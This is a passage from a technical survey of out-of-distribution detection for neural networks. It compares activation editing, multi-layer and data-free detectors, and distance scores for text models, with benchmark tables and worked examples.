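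This score needs no training statistics and can be combined with a logit-based score. Wan and colleagues report that it reduced the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 7.79%, compared with 15.05% for ASH-S. They used blurred and noisy versions of ID images to choose the weight for combining the scores. The score assumes that OOD images rarely contain the patterns the network has learned, so if the network was trained on trucks, a tractor with clearly visible wheels might be classed as ID.

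### Why scaling fails with negative activations

The argument for scaling assumes that activations are never negative, which is true after a ReLU. Then Q is at least as large as Q_p, so r is at least 1 and the multiplier always enlarges the activations. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that many recent networks have no ReLU at the penultimate layer. Eight of the ten high-scoring ImageNet networks they list can have negative activations there.

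For an input with activations (−4, −3, 2, 4), keeping the top two gives Q = −1 and Q_p = 6, so r is −0.17 and the multiplier is 0.85, which shrinks the activations when it was meant to enlarge them. If the first two values were −2 and −1 instead, Q would be 3 and the multiplier 1.65. The multiplier therefore depends on how much the negative values cancel the positive ones, and is a poor measure of how spread out the activations are. If Q_p is close to zero, r can become a very large positive or negative number.

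Guglielmo and Masana found a second problem that affects ReLU networks too. SCALE's theory requires ID activations to have a higher ratio of mean to standard deviation than OOD activations. This was false in three of the four main OpenOOD setups, all of which use ReLU. In those three, over a wide range of percentiles, pruning separated ID from OOD inputs better than scaling did.

### Replacing the magnitudes with a fixed profile

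Guglielmo and Masana's alternative, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), keeps the order of an input's activations but replaces their values. Before deployment, the engineer sorts each ID image's activations from largest to smallest and averages the sorted lists position by position to get a reference profile with one number per feature.

For example, sorting the activations (0.8, 0.9, 1.2) and (1.4, 0.3, 0.7) from largest to smallest gives (1.2, 0.9, 0.8) and (1.4, 0.7, 0.3), which average to (1.3, 0.8, 0.55). At test time, an input's largest activation becomes 1.3, its second-largest 0.8 and its smallest 0.55, with each new value in the same position as the one it replaces. The earlier OOD input (0.5, 0.7, 9) therefore becomes (0.55, 0.8, 1.3). The final layer computes logits from these values, and the energy of the logits is the score.

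The method works with negative activations, needs no labels and has no settings to tune. For 1,024 features, the profile takes up 4 kilobytes. In tests with CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a few in-distribution images were enough to improve on the plain energy score, and held-out images worked as well as training images.

RAS gives every input the same set of activation values, so the score depends only on how the neurons rank. The ID input (0.8, 0.9, 1.2) has the same order as (0.5, 0.7, 9), so RAS gives them identical scores, whereas clipping could give them different ones. RAS relies on unfamiliar inputs activating an unusual combination of neurons, so it will miss an OOD input with a familiar ranking.

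Guglielmo and Masana compared RAS with other edits on eight combinations of dataset and network. They tuned the other methods on held-out OOD data and reported their best settings. All the methods used the energy score, and the figures are average AUROCs.

| ID dataset and network | No edit | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00% | 89.31% | 89.47% | 82.90% | 85.18% | 90.24% |
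| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15% | 80.52% | 80.34% | 81.52% | 81.29% | 82.09% |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51% | 88.13% | 88.02% | 90.51% | 90.29% | 89.51% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03% | 87.15% | 85.44% | 89.68% | 90.42% | 86.55% |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76% | 84.27% | 63.24% | 56.18% | 59.05% | 83.78% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36% | 77.87% | 31.68% | 32.59% | 60.10% | 83.31% |
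| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36% | 80.85% | 16.89% | 26.86% | 65.22% | 84.86% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35% | 79.12% | 22.32% | 22.68% | 68.64% | 81.48% |

RAS improved on the plain energy score in all eight setups. Guglielmo and Masana say that it outperformed the other methods in all but one setup. This is true for FPR95, but RAS had the best AUROC in only five setups.

On ImageNet, lowering only the activations above the profile improved the average AUROC by 2.01 points, raising only those below it improved it by 2.17, and doing both improved it by 2.86. On CIFAR-10, lowering alone improved the average by 1.53 points, while doing both improved it by only 0.20 and made detection of SVHN images worse by 2.97 points. Most of the improvement came from a narrower spread of energy scores for both ID and OOD inputs.

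Editing the activations can change the predicted class, but with RAS no network's accuracy fell by more than 0.21 points. An engineer can avoid this loss by using the original logits for classification and the edited ones only for detection.

RAS can also replace scaling vectors to length one before a Mahalanobis fit, since every edited vector has the same length. On three ImageNet networks, this lowered the FPR95 of Mahalanobis++ by 1.3 to 3.1 points, but it requires sorting each input's activations.

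### Strong on one network, near chance on another

Müller and Hein's comparison of 44 networks gives an average FPR95 of 41.9% for ViM, 48.9% for nearest neighbours and 90.7% for ASH. Random scores would give 95%.

ASH-S, the version of ASH tested, beat the plain energy score on only five of the 44 networks. These five included all four ResNets in the comparison, the type of network on which ASH had its best published ImageNet results. On the ResNet-50 with contrastive training, ASH had the lowest FPR95 of any method tested, at 40.6%. Its FPR95 was above 90% on most of the other networks.

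The faulty ratio explains only part of this collapse, because ASH-P doesn't scale activations and its AUROC on ConvNeXt-B was still 16.89%. SCALE uses the ratio without pruning and reached 65.22% on the same network, which suggests that pruning did more damage than scaling. ASH prunes the lowest activations. After a ReLU these are zeros and carry little evidence, but without one they can be large negative numbers that matter as much to the logits as the large positive ones.

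An AUROC of 16.89% also means the detector usually ranked OOD inputs as more familiar than ID ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC to 83.11%, but an engineer can't know the sign is wrong without OOD samples to test on.

ReAct assumes that OOD images have larger top activations than ID images, and it can also fail when they don't. Guglielmo and Masana found that the assumption held on the ImageNet ResNet-50, but that OOD images had smaller top activations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Clipping raised the AUROC by about three points on the ResNet-50 and slightly lowered it on the ResNet-18.

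The same architecture can give opposite results after different training. The ResNet-50 on which ReAct helped has an accuracy of 76.2%. Müller and Hein tested another ResNet-50 with an accuracy of 80.9%, and there ReAct had an FPR95 of 99.4%. The unedited energy score already had an FPR95 of 95.9% on that network, so clipping had no useful signal to improve. ReAct improved on energy on 32 of the 44 networks, but its average FPR95 was only two points lower (51.0% against 53.0%) because its failures were large.

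Published results on one or two networks are therefore weak evidence of how well an editing method will work on another. Before using such a method, an engineer should check whether the network's penultimate activations can be negative and compare the edited score with the plain energy score on that network. The first check requires only a few ID images, but the comparison also requires some OOD inputs.

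## Choosing and combining layers

Most of the detectors described so far use only the penultimate layer. But a network produces features at every hidden layer, and an input that looks ordinary at one layer may look unusual at another.

### What early and late layers keep

Early layers respond to colours and textures, but later layers lose part of this information and keep more of what separates the classes. A tissue sample from an unfamiliar scanner may therefore stand out at an early layer because its colours differ from those in the training images. An unfamiliar bird species may have the same colours and textures as familiar ones and so stand out only at a late layer.

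Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, show how much the best layer varies across datasets. They computed Mahalanobis distances at the four main blocks of a ResNet and fitted a weight for each block on one OOD dataset at a time, as Lee and colleagues had done. The fit gave more weight to early blocks for MIDOG (microscope images of tissue), middle blocks for PhaKIR (endoscopy frames) and late blocks for ImageNet-1K.

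Part of this difference may arise because the benchmarks use different kinds of OOD images. MIDOG's near-OOD images come from domains that are not in its ID set, so they differ mainly in appearance. The near-OOD images for ImageNet-1K show new classes in photos of the same general kind.

### A detector on one early layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019), Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that features trained to separate classes are poorly suited to telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Their detector averages the absolute activations in each channel (feature map) of one layer and fits a one-class support vector machine to the averages. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the training features and gives high OOD scores to inputs outside that boundary.

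They chose the layer by fitting such a detector at every layer and keeping the one that made the fewest errors on the ID test images and one OOD dataset. They describe the approach as needing no OOD samples, which is true of the fitting but not of the choice of layer. On a 44-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the thirteenth residual layer was best with each of four OOD datasets. But with the same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, the best layer was the ninth.

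The table gives the FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, without the gradient step for the early-layer detector. The Mahalanobis detector used late features.

| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Early layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet | 36.15% | 19.88% | 68.38% | 7.93% |
| LSUN | 27.83% | 8.72% | 63.53% | 2.49% |
| iSUN | 29.98% | 9.95% | 66.17% | 7.38% |
| SVHN | 21.17% | 9.75% | 16.91% | 4.44% |

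The early layer performed much better than ODIN, even though ODIN's settings were chosen using OOD samples. But the first three datasets consist of larger photos shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and shrinking may leave traces that an early layer detects. A test with CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset would have avoided this problem, because its images have the same original size as those in CIFAR-10.

Later evidence favours the last layer. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) tested the layers of seven kinds of pretrained image network one at a time, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. Most networks had their highest AUROC and lowest FPR95 at the final layer. But the test put early layers at a disadvantage because it passed their features through a classification or projection step trained for the final layer, whereas Abdelzad and colleagues fitted a new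 detector at each layer.

### Gram matrices: which channels are active together

Channel averages hide whether two channels were active in the same place. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, keep this information:

1. At each layer, write the activations as a matrix F with one row per channel and one column per position, and compute the Gram matrix G = FFᵀ. Each entry multiplies two channels position by position and adds up the products.
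2. Group the training images by the class that the network predicts, and store the smallest and largest value of every entry for each class.
3. For a new input, compare each entry with the range for its predicted class. An entry inside the range counts as 0. An entry below it counts as (minimum − value)/|minimum|, and an entry above it as (value − maximum)/|maximum|.
4. Add up these violations within each layer, divide the sum by the layer's average on held-out ID images, and add the results over all layers.

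Suppose a layer has two channels and four positions, and the network classifies both images below as cats.

| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel averages | G₁₁ | G₁₂ | G₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 and 0.75 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar image | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 1 | 1 and 0.75 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Range for training cats | | | | 4 to 8 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 6 |

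The two images have the same channel averages, so a detector that uses only averages can't tell them apart. In the unfamiliar image, the two channels are never active at the same position, so G₁₂ falls below its range and adds (2 − 0)/2 = 1 to the score. The ordinary cat image scores 0.

Sastry and Oore also raise the activations to powers from 1 to 10 before multiplying, and take the corresponding root of the result. Higher powers emphasise the strongest activations. In the ordinary cat's first channel, the activation of 2 contributes 4 of the 6 in G₁₁. If the activations are squared first, it contributes 16 of the 18 before the root is taken.

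The method needs training inputs and hidden activations, but no labels or OOD samples. Storage can be a problem. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct pairs of channels, so with ten powers and 1,000 classes, its minima and maxima would come to about 2.6 billion numbers. Sastry and Oore therefore store only the sum of each row of the Gram matrix, which would reduce the total to about 10 million and changed their results by less than half a point.

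Gram matrices remain competitive on some tasks. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues on ICONIC-444, a set of industrial inspection images, the Gram matrix detector with a ResNet-18 had the highest average AUROC of 23 detectors, 97.55%. With a compact transformer, its average fell to 88.75%. On PhaKIR, its average was 36.46%, well below chance.

### Following an input from cluster to cluster

Adding up layer scores treats the layers as unrelated. The Latent Sequential Gaussian Mixture, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose, also models how inputs move between layers. It fits a mixture of Gaussians to the training features at each chosen layer, without labels, and counts how often images in one layer's cluster j go to cluster k in the next. For a new input with features f_i at layer i, it then computes

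a_i(k) = p(f_i | cluster k) · [sum over j of P(k | j) · a_{i−1}(j)]

and adds up the final layer's values to get the joint density of the whole path. The OOD score is −log of that density. The recursion avoids listing every possible path, whose number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Suppose the first layer has clusters for fur and metal, and the second has clusters for animals and vehicles. Of the training images in the fur cluster, 98% go to the animal cluster and 2% to the vehicle cluster. An input at the centre of the fur cluster in the first layer and the centre of the vehicle cluster in the second looks ordinary at each layer, so a sum of separate layer scores won't flag it. But going from fur to vehicle is 49 times less probable than going from fur to animal. If the clusters are otherwise alike, a score based on the negative log-probability of the whole path is higher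 by ln 49, or about 3.9.

That addition may be too small to matter, because with 512 Gaussian features, −log p already has a standard deviation of 16 across ordinary inputs. Xu and colleagues show that their model reduces to the summed Mahalanobis score when it assigns each input only to the nearest cluster at each layer and ignores transitions.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on 35 pairs of a network and an OOD dataset, using a ResNet, a DenseNet and a wide ResNet. It had the highest AUROC in 30 pairs, but 14 of those were on synthetic noise. On the wide ResNet, trained on TinyImageNet, it detected only 44.2% of LSUN scenes when accepting 95% of ID inputs, which was still the best result for that pair. They compared the full model with mixtures at single layers, but not with a plain sum of those mixtures' scores. Their results therefore support using several layers, but don't show how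 much the transitions contribute.

### Selecting layers by entropy

*Mysteries of the Deep* selects layers using only unlabelled ID images. It works on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies a photo by comparing its features with those of prompts such as "a photo of a cat", and a softmax turns the similarities into class probabilities. The largest probability is the score, as in maximum softmax probability. This score, called maximum concept matching (MCM), normally uses only the final layer.

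Meza De la Jara and colleagues compute MCM at intermediate layers too, and average it over combinations of up to five layers that always include the last. For each combination, they sort the scores of ID images into a histogram and compute its entropy:

H = −[sum over bins of p_b · log p_b]

Here p_b is the share of images in bin b. The entropy is 0.80 if four bins hold 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the images, and 1.39 if each holds 25%. The method selects the combination with the lowest entropy, because concentrated ID scores should be easier to separate from OOD scores.

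Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a layer will detect out-of-distribution inputs, since a layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing. In their comparison of selection rules, selecting by entropy did best, but choosing layers at random did about as well on average, with much more variation between choices.

The table compares FPR95 for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image network and ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset.

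| OOD dataset | Final layer | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.67% | 15.98% |
| SUN | 37.41% | 45.58% |
| Places | 43.67% | 35.71% |
| Textures | 57.34% | 25.51% |
| Average | 42.27% | 30.70% |

The selected layers helped most on Textures and made detection worse on SUN. On the near-OOD datasets NINCO and SSB-hard, they raised the average AUROC from 68.12% to 75.71% and lowered the FPR95 from 85.08% to 74.77%, so the detector still accepted about three quarters of these images as in-distribution.

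Meza De la Jara and colleagues report gains of up to 10% on far-OOD data and over 7% on near-OOD data compared with the best training-free methods. The near-OOD figure matches the gain over plain MCM. SeTAR, a stronger training-free method, had a near-OOD AUROC of 72.63%, and the selected layers improve on it by about three points. On far-OOD data, SeTAR combined with another variant of MCM had an average FPR95 of 33.12%, only 2.4 points higher than that of the selected layers.

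The benefit also depends on the network. On the larger ViT-L/14 version of CLIP, combining layers lowered the FPR95 only from 37.16% to 37.09%. Ordinary supervised transformers also gained little, which Meza De la Jara and colleagues attribute to redundancy between layers. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) applies the same idea to a medical version of CLIP and computes the entropy at several resolutions. It finds that the useful depth varies with the type of medical image.

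### Comparing class averages at three depths

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler score for ordinary classifiers. At each of the last three stages of a convolutional network, the method averages the feature maps and scales the resulting vector to length one. Each class's prototype is the mean of its vectors, also scaled to length one. A new input's score at a stage is its cosine similarity to the closest prototype. The OOD score is 1 minus the average of these similarities over the three stages, so similarities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 give 0.03, while 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 give 0.15.

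The detector needs labels, but a tenth of the training data was nearly enough on the CIFAR datasets. The next table gives the detector's average AUROC on four networks. The CIFAR-10 averages cover five OOD datasets, and the ImageNet-1K averages cover four.

| ID dataset and network | Mahalanobis | Best alternative | Prototype Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.61% | 92.66% (ESOOD) | 95.00% |
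| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-100 | 88.83% | 95.13% (ViM) | 96.13% |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 83.62% | 88.99% (LaREx) | 87.00% |
| ImageNet-1K, RegNet | 61.48% | 92.92% (ReAct) | 89.40% |

ESOOD uses one-class support vector machines at several layers, and LaREx estimates uncertainty from repeated runs with random parts of the features switched off. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Prototype Fusion had a lower FPR95 than LaREx (43.02% against 45.62%), so the ranking of the two on this model depends on the measure.

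Prototype Fusion's abstract highlights improvements of 4.41 points in AUROC and 13.58 in FPR95 over NNGuide, a neighbour-based detector. These results come from the RegNet, where ReAct beat Prototype Fusion on both measures. But ReAct was again inconsistent, with an AUROC of only 23.87% on iNaturalist with the ResNet-50.

Prototype Fusion does worst when the OOD classes resemble the training classes. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 96.33% with SVHN as the OOD dataset but only 67.57% with CIFAR-10, where maximum softmax probability reached 75.72%.

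### Fitting one model to all the layers

PRISM, a detector by Krumpl and colleagues, joins the layers before fitting anything. It takes the output of each main stage of a convolutional network, or of regularly spaced blocks in a transformer. It averages each output over positions, scales each layer's vector to length one and joins the vectors end to end. The diffusion detector described earlier also joins layers this way.

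PRISM then finds the 512 directions in which the joined training vectors vary most. Within the subspace they span, it computes an input's Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, using a shared covariance. It also computes the squared length of the part of the input's joined vector that lies outside the subspace. ViM uses a similar measure at one layer, but without squaring the length. PRISM multiplies the distance by the squared length to get the OOD score, so there are no weights to choose.

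A joint model of several layers can detect unusual combinations of features that separate layer scores miss. Suppose two layers supply one feature each, both with mean 0 and variance 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both have a squared distance of 2.25 from the mean at each layer, for a sum of 4.5. With the joint covariance, the squared distance is 2.4 for the first input and 45 for the second.

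Krumpl and colleagues compared PRISM with 22 other detectors, keeping PRISM's settings the same throughout. Its AUROC averaged 93.92% over natural, medical and industrial images, compared with 89.13% for Mahalanobis++. They also tested each half of the score alone, which helps separate the effect of the layers from that of the scoring formula. The ImageNet and industrial figures below are averages over three networks, and the medical figures cover three tasks with one network each.

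| Images | Mahalanobis++, penultimate layer | Joined layers, distance only | Joined layers, remainder only | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 89.42% | 89.94% | 76.39% | 89.88% |
| Medical | 84.09% | 91.42% | 95.72% | 94.86% |
| Industrial | 91.61% | 95.21% | 93.82% | 95.67% |

The first two columns both use a Gaussian model of scaled features, so the difference between them comes mainly from the extra layers. The difference is about seven points on medical images and half a point on ImageNet-1K.

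PRISM also does clearly worse than other methods on some tasks. On SSB-hard, with an ImageNet ResNet-50, it had an AUROC of 68.82% and an FPR95 of 82.70%. The relative Mahalanobis distance did better on both, with 75.47% and 70.78%. On one industrial task, recognising food-grade material, PRISM's AUROC of 90.13% was slightly below that of maximum softmax probability (90.61%) and well below that of Gram matrices (95.89%). The averages give near-, far- and "extreme"-OOD data equal weight, so near-OOD detection counts for only a third of the ImageNet result. The extreme data for ImageNet-1K are digits and small pictures of clothing.

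### One layer or several

For a classifier of natural photos that may receive images of new classes, the penultimate layer is a reasonable choice. Combining layers gained almost nothing on average on ImageNet-1K, and both Prototype Fusion and PRISM did poorly on some near-OOD tests. Using a single layer also means fewer design decisions, which an engineer can't check properly without OOD samples. Mahalanobis++ and most recent editing methods use the penultimate layer, so there are more published results to compare with.

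Several layers are most worth using when unfamiliar inputs are likely to differ in appearance, for example because of a new scanner, material or camera. On PhaKIR, Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 71.69% and PRISM had 92.60%. Computation is rarely a reason to avoid the extra layers, since the network produces their features anyway. PRISM added less than 1% to the running time of an ImageNet ResNet-50 with batches of at least 16 images.

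If several layers seem worthwhile, one from each main stage is a sensible start, because neighbouring layers tend to carry similar information. Meza De la Jara and colleagues found that combinations of three to six layers worked best on CLIP.

### Pooling, scaling and weighting

The next choice is how to reduce each layer's feature maps to a vector. The usual method is to average over positions, which also works for transformers, where the positions are image patches. Positive and negative activations may cancel in the average, but averaging their absolute values prevents this. Gram matrices keep more information about textures but need much more storage.

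The layers' distances then need a common scale. An ordinary input has a Mahalanobis distance of about 64 at a layer with 64 features and about 512 at one with 512, with standard deviations of about 11 and 32. If an OOD input raises the first distance by 40 and leaves the second unchanged, the increase is 3.5 standard deviations at the first layer but only 1.2 in the plain sum of the two distances, because the larger layer contributes most of the random variation. If the engineer subtracts each layer's average and divides by its standard deviation before adding, the same input raises the sum by 2.5 standard deviations, assuming the layers vary independently. The averages and standard deviations should come from held-out ID images.

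Scaling each layer's vector to length one, as PRISM does, stops layers with large activations from dominating a joint model. However, distances computed separately for each layer from the scaled vectors still grow with the number of features.

The last choice is how to weight the layers. Fitting the weights on outliers can work very well when those outliers resemble those the detector will receive. The weighted Mahalanobis sum averaged 98.41% AUROC on the medical tasks, better than PRISM, but only 54.41% on ImageNet-1K. Even the two near-OOD datasets for ImageNet, SSB-hard and NINCO, led to different weights. Without representative outliers, equal weights are the safer option. In Gul and colleagues' comparison, they did better on all three ID datasets than schemes that favoured the earliest, middle or last of three stages.

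## Working without training data or classes

The weights of a classifier downloaded without its training data still contain some information about those data. Language models and image generators have no fixed list of classes, so a detector cannot measure an input's distance from class means.

### Training statistics stored in the network

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which keep activations on a common scale. During training, these layers estimate the mean μ and variance σ² of each channel's activations. The finished network stores both numbers and uses them to standardise the activations a of every new input:

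y = (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Anyone who has the weights also has the training mean and variance of every channel.

Begon and Geurts use these numbers to score new images without any samples. For each channel, they compute the mean M and standard deviation S of the standardised activations over all positions in the image. Across the training data, these activations have a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 1, so an image is suspicious if M is far from 0 or S is far from 1 in many channels. One of their scores averages M² over all the channels in the network, and another averages (S − 1)².

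Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. An image with an average activation of 2.1 in that channel has M = 0.2 and adds 0.04 to the sum of M². An image with an average activation of 3 has M = 2 and adds 4. The score resembles a Mahalanobis distance to one overall mean with all correlations set to zero, so it can't detect unusual combinations of channel values that are each ordinary on their own.

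On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the M² score had an AUROC of 100% on random noise, but only 34.21% on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet photos, and 22.67% on LSUN scenes. The last two results are well below chance, so the score usually ranked these photos as more familiar than new CIFAR-10 images.

### The length and direction of the features

The final layer's weights provide other scores. The logit of class k depends on the lengths of the feature vector f and the class's weight vector w_k, and on the angle θ between them:

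z_k = ‖w_k‖ · ‖f‖ · cos θ + b_k

Training raises the correct class's logit, which it can do by making the feature vector f longer or by turning it towards the class's weight vector w_k. Begon and Geurts therefore treat a short feature vector, or a large angle between it and the predicted class's weight vector, as a sign of an OOD input.

The angle and length scores can disagree. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8), the features (3, 4) point in the same direction and give a weighted sum of 5. The features (10, 0) give a larger sum, 6, only because the vector is longer, and their cosine with the weights is 0.6. The angle score therefore ranks (10, 0) as less familiar than (3, 4), while the length score ranks it as more familiar. On Tiny ImageNet, the angle score had an AUROC of 88.35% and the length score 80.19%. A long vector may raise the logits of several classes at once, so length alone is weak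 evidence that the input fits any class.

### One combined score

No single score worked on every dataset, so Begon and Geurts add up 14 of them, including the maximum softmax probability. The scores have very different ranges, and there is no direct way to put them on a common scale without in-distribution samples. Begon and Geurts therefore run images of random noise through the network, compute each score's mean and standard deviation on the noise, and use these to standardise the score before adding it to the others.

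The next table gives AUROC values for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50. The supervised detector is a linear classifier that takes the individual scores as input. Begon and Geurts trained it on half of the ID test images and half of the same OOD dataset.

| OOD dataset | Maximum softmax | Batch-normalisation means (M²) | Combined score | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 89.27% | 100.00% | 97.84% | 100.00% |
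| SVHN | 91.89% | 80.29% | 97.83% | 99.75% |
| MNIST | 90.76% | 93.97% | 96.47% | 100.00% |
| FashionMNIST | 91.97% | 69.39% | 95.86% | 99.70% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 87.05% | 34.21% | 88.86% | 90.82% |
| LSUN | 90.08% | 22.67% | 91.61% | 96.14% |

The combined score did much better than maximum softmax probability on digits and clothing, but gained less than two points on the two photo datasets. On Tiny ImageNet it came within two points of the supervised detector, partly because that detector reached only 90.82% despite training on Tiny ImageNet images. The individual scores therefore contain little more information about that dataset. In a separate test with unseen classes that closely resembled the training classes, Begon and Geurts found the batch-normalisation scores useless.

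A user still needs some ID data to turn the combined score into a decision. On a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the middle half of the ID test images scored between −153 and −123, and the middle half of the Tiny ImageNet images scored between −121 and −79. A threshold of −122 would separate them fairly well, but a user cannot determine that number from the weights alone, and it changes with the network. Begon and Geurts recommend setting the threshold with a few inputs collected after deployment.

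### Measuring how sharply a layer responds

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, usually normalise each input by its own mean and variance, so they store no training statistics and the batch-normalisation scores don't apply to them. BLOOD, the detector by Jelenić and colleagues, needs only a transformer's weights. It measures how much a layer's output changes when that layer's input changes slightly.

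Let h be an input's features at one layer. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to h. The OOD score is the squared Frobenius norm of J, which is the sum of its squared entries:

OOD score(x) = ‖J‖² = sum over i and j of J_ij²

Jelenić and colleagues hypothesise that training makes the steps between layers smooth for in-distribution inputs but not for out-of-distribution ones, so a larger sum suggests that an input is out-of-distribution.

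Between two layers with 768 features each, J has 589,824 entries, and computing them all takes 768 forward evaluations. BLOOD instead estimates ‖J‖², the sum of the squared entries, using random vectors v and w whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes wᵀJv, squares it and averages the result over many pairs of vectors. The square contains the terms J_ij² · w_i² · v_j², whose random factors average 1, and cross terms, which average 0, so its expected value is ‖J‖².

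For example, let J have the rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), so the true sum is 4 + 1 + 0 + 9 = 14. If every entry of v and w is 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four different cases, because flipping every sign in v or in w doesn't change the square.

| v | Jv | Square for w = (1, 1) | Square for w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | 6² = 36 | 0² = 0 |
| (1, −1) | (1, −3) | (−2)² = 4 | 4² = 16 |

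The average is (36 + 0 + 4 + 16)/4 = 14, the correct value, but a single draw can be as low as 0 or as high as 36. Jelenić and colleagues draw Gaussian entries and average over 50 pairs. Even then, the standard error for one input is at least 20% of the true value.

### Results on text classifiers

Jelenić and colleagues tested BLOOD on two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, after fine-tuning each on eight text classification datasets. The OOD texts came from the One Billion Word Benchmark, a large and varied text collection. One version of BLOOD averages the score over all layers, and another uses only the last step between layers. The last-step version usually worked better, and the table gives its average AUROC over the eight datasets.

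| Network | Maximum softmax | Energy | BLOOD | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.5% | 83.4% | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| ELECTRA | 80.3% | 82.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% |

Jelenić and colleagues conclude that BLOOD outperforms other methods that need no training data. The averages support this for ELECTRA, but for RoBERTa the energy score, which needs only the logits, did better on average. The Mahalanobis distance did better still, but it needs labelled training data.

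The difference between the networks fits the explanation behind the method. Jelenić and colleagues measured how far the features at each layer moved during fine-tuning. The difference in smoothness between ID and OOD inputs was largest at the layers whose features moved most, and in ELECTRA the last layer's features moved most.

BLOOD can fail when the task is easy, because a network can learn an easy task without making the transformations of OOD texts sharper. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a patent classification task to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC on ELECTRA fell from 96.72% to 71.71%, while the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 78.56% to 93.23%. When they simplified two other datasets in the same way, BLOOD's AUROC on ELECTRA changed by less than one percentage point.

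BLOOD is also weak at detecting new classes. With half of the topics in a newsgroup collection as ID classes and the other half as OOD, it reached an AUROC of 61.61% on RoBERTa, against 69.46% for maximum softmax probability. It compared better with other detectors when the task stayed the same but the source of the text changed. On an ELECTRA network trained on sentences from film reviews, BLOOD detected Yelp reviews with an AUROC of 59.35%, which is still close to chance, while maximum softmax probability had 42.96% and the Mahalanobis distance 39.31%. Jelenić and colleagues suspect that the other detectors failed because Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues to their sentiment, which makes the classifier more confident.

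### Distances for models that generate text

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a feature vector for every token at every layer. A detector must choose a layer and reduce the token vectors to one score. Text classifiers often predict the class from the last-layer features of a special marker token, and BLOOD uses that token. Models that generate text usually have no such token, so detectors commonly average the features of all the tokens at a late layer.

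Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, detect OOD inputs to models that summarise or translate. These models have an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. They average the encoder's final-layer features over the input tokens to get one vector, and the decoder's over the output tokens to get another. They then fit one Gaussian to the input vectors of the training texts and one to the vectors of their reference outputs. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input or output vector to the corresponding Gaussian serves as an OOD score.

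Ren and colleagues also adapt the relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to one Gaussian from the distance to another. Without classes, the two Gaussians would be identical and every input would score 0. They therefore fit the second Gaussian to a different dataset, which for summarisation is a large collection of web text. The score then measures whether a text fits the model's training domain better than it fits text in general.

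The summariser was a PEGASUS model fine-tuned on XSum, a set of BBC articles with short summaries. The table compares AUROC values for the distances and for perplexity, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to its own output.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Newsroom articles | Reddit stories | SAMSum dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 42.4% | 66.5% | 90.9% | 85.1% |
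| Input, Mahalanobis | 65.1% | 79.9% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
| Input, relative | 82.8% | 93.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 94.4% | 93.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Output, relative | 95.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

News from other publishers was harder to detect than stories and dialogues, and perplexity ranked the CNN and Daily Mail articles as slightly more familiar than new BBC ones. Output distances worked best on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, perhaps because bad summaries look very different from reference summaries. Ren and colleagues found that the model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A disadvantage of output distances is that the model must write the summary before the detector can score it.

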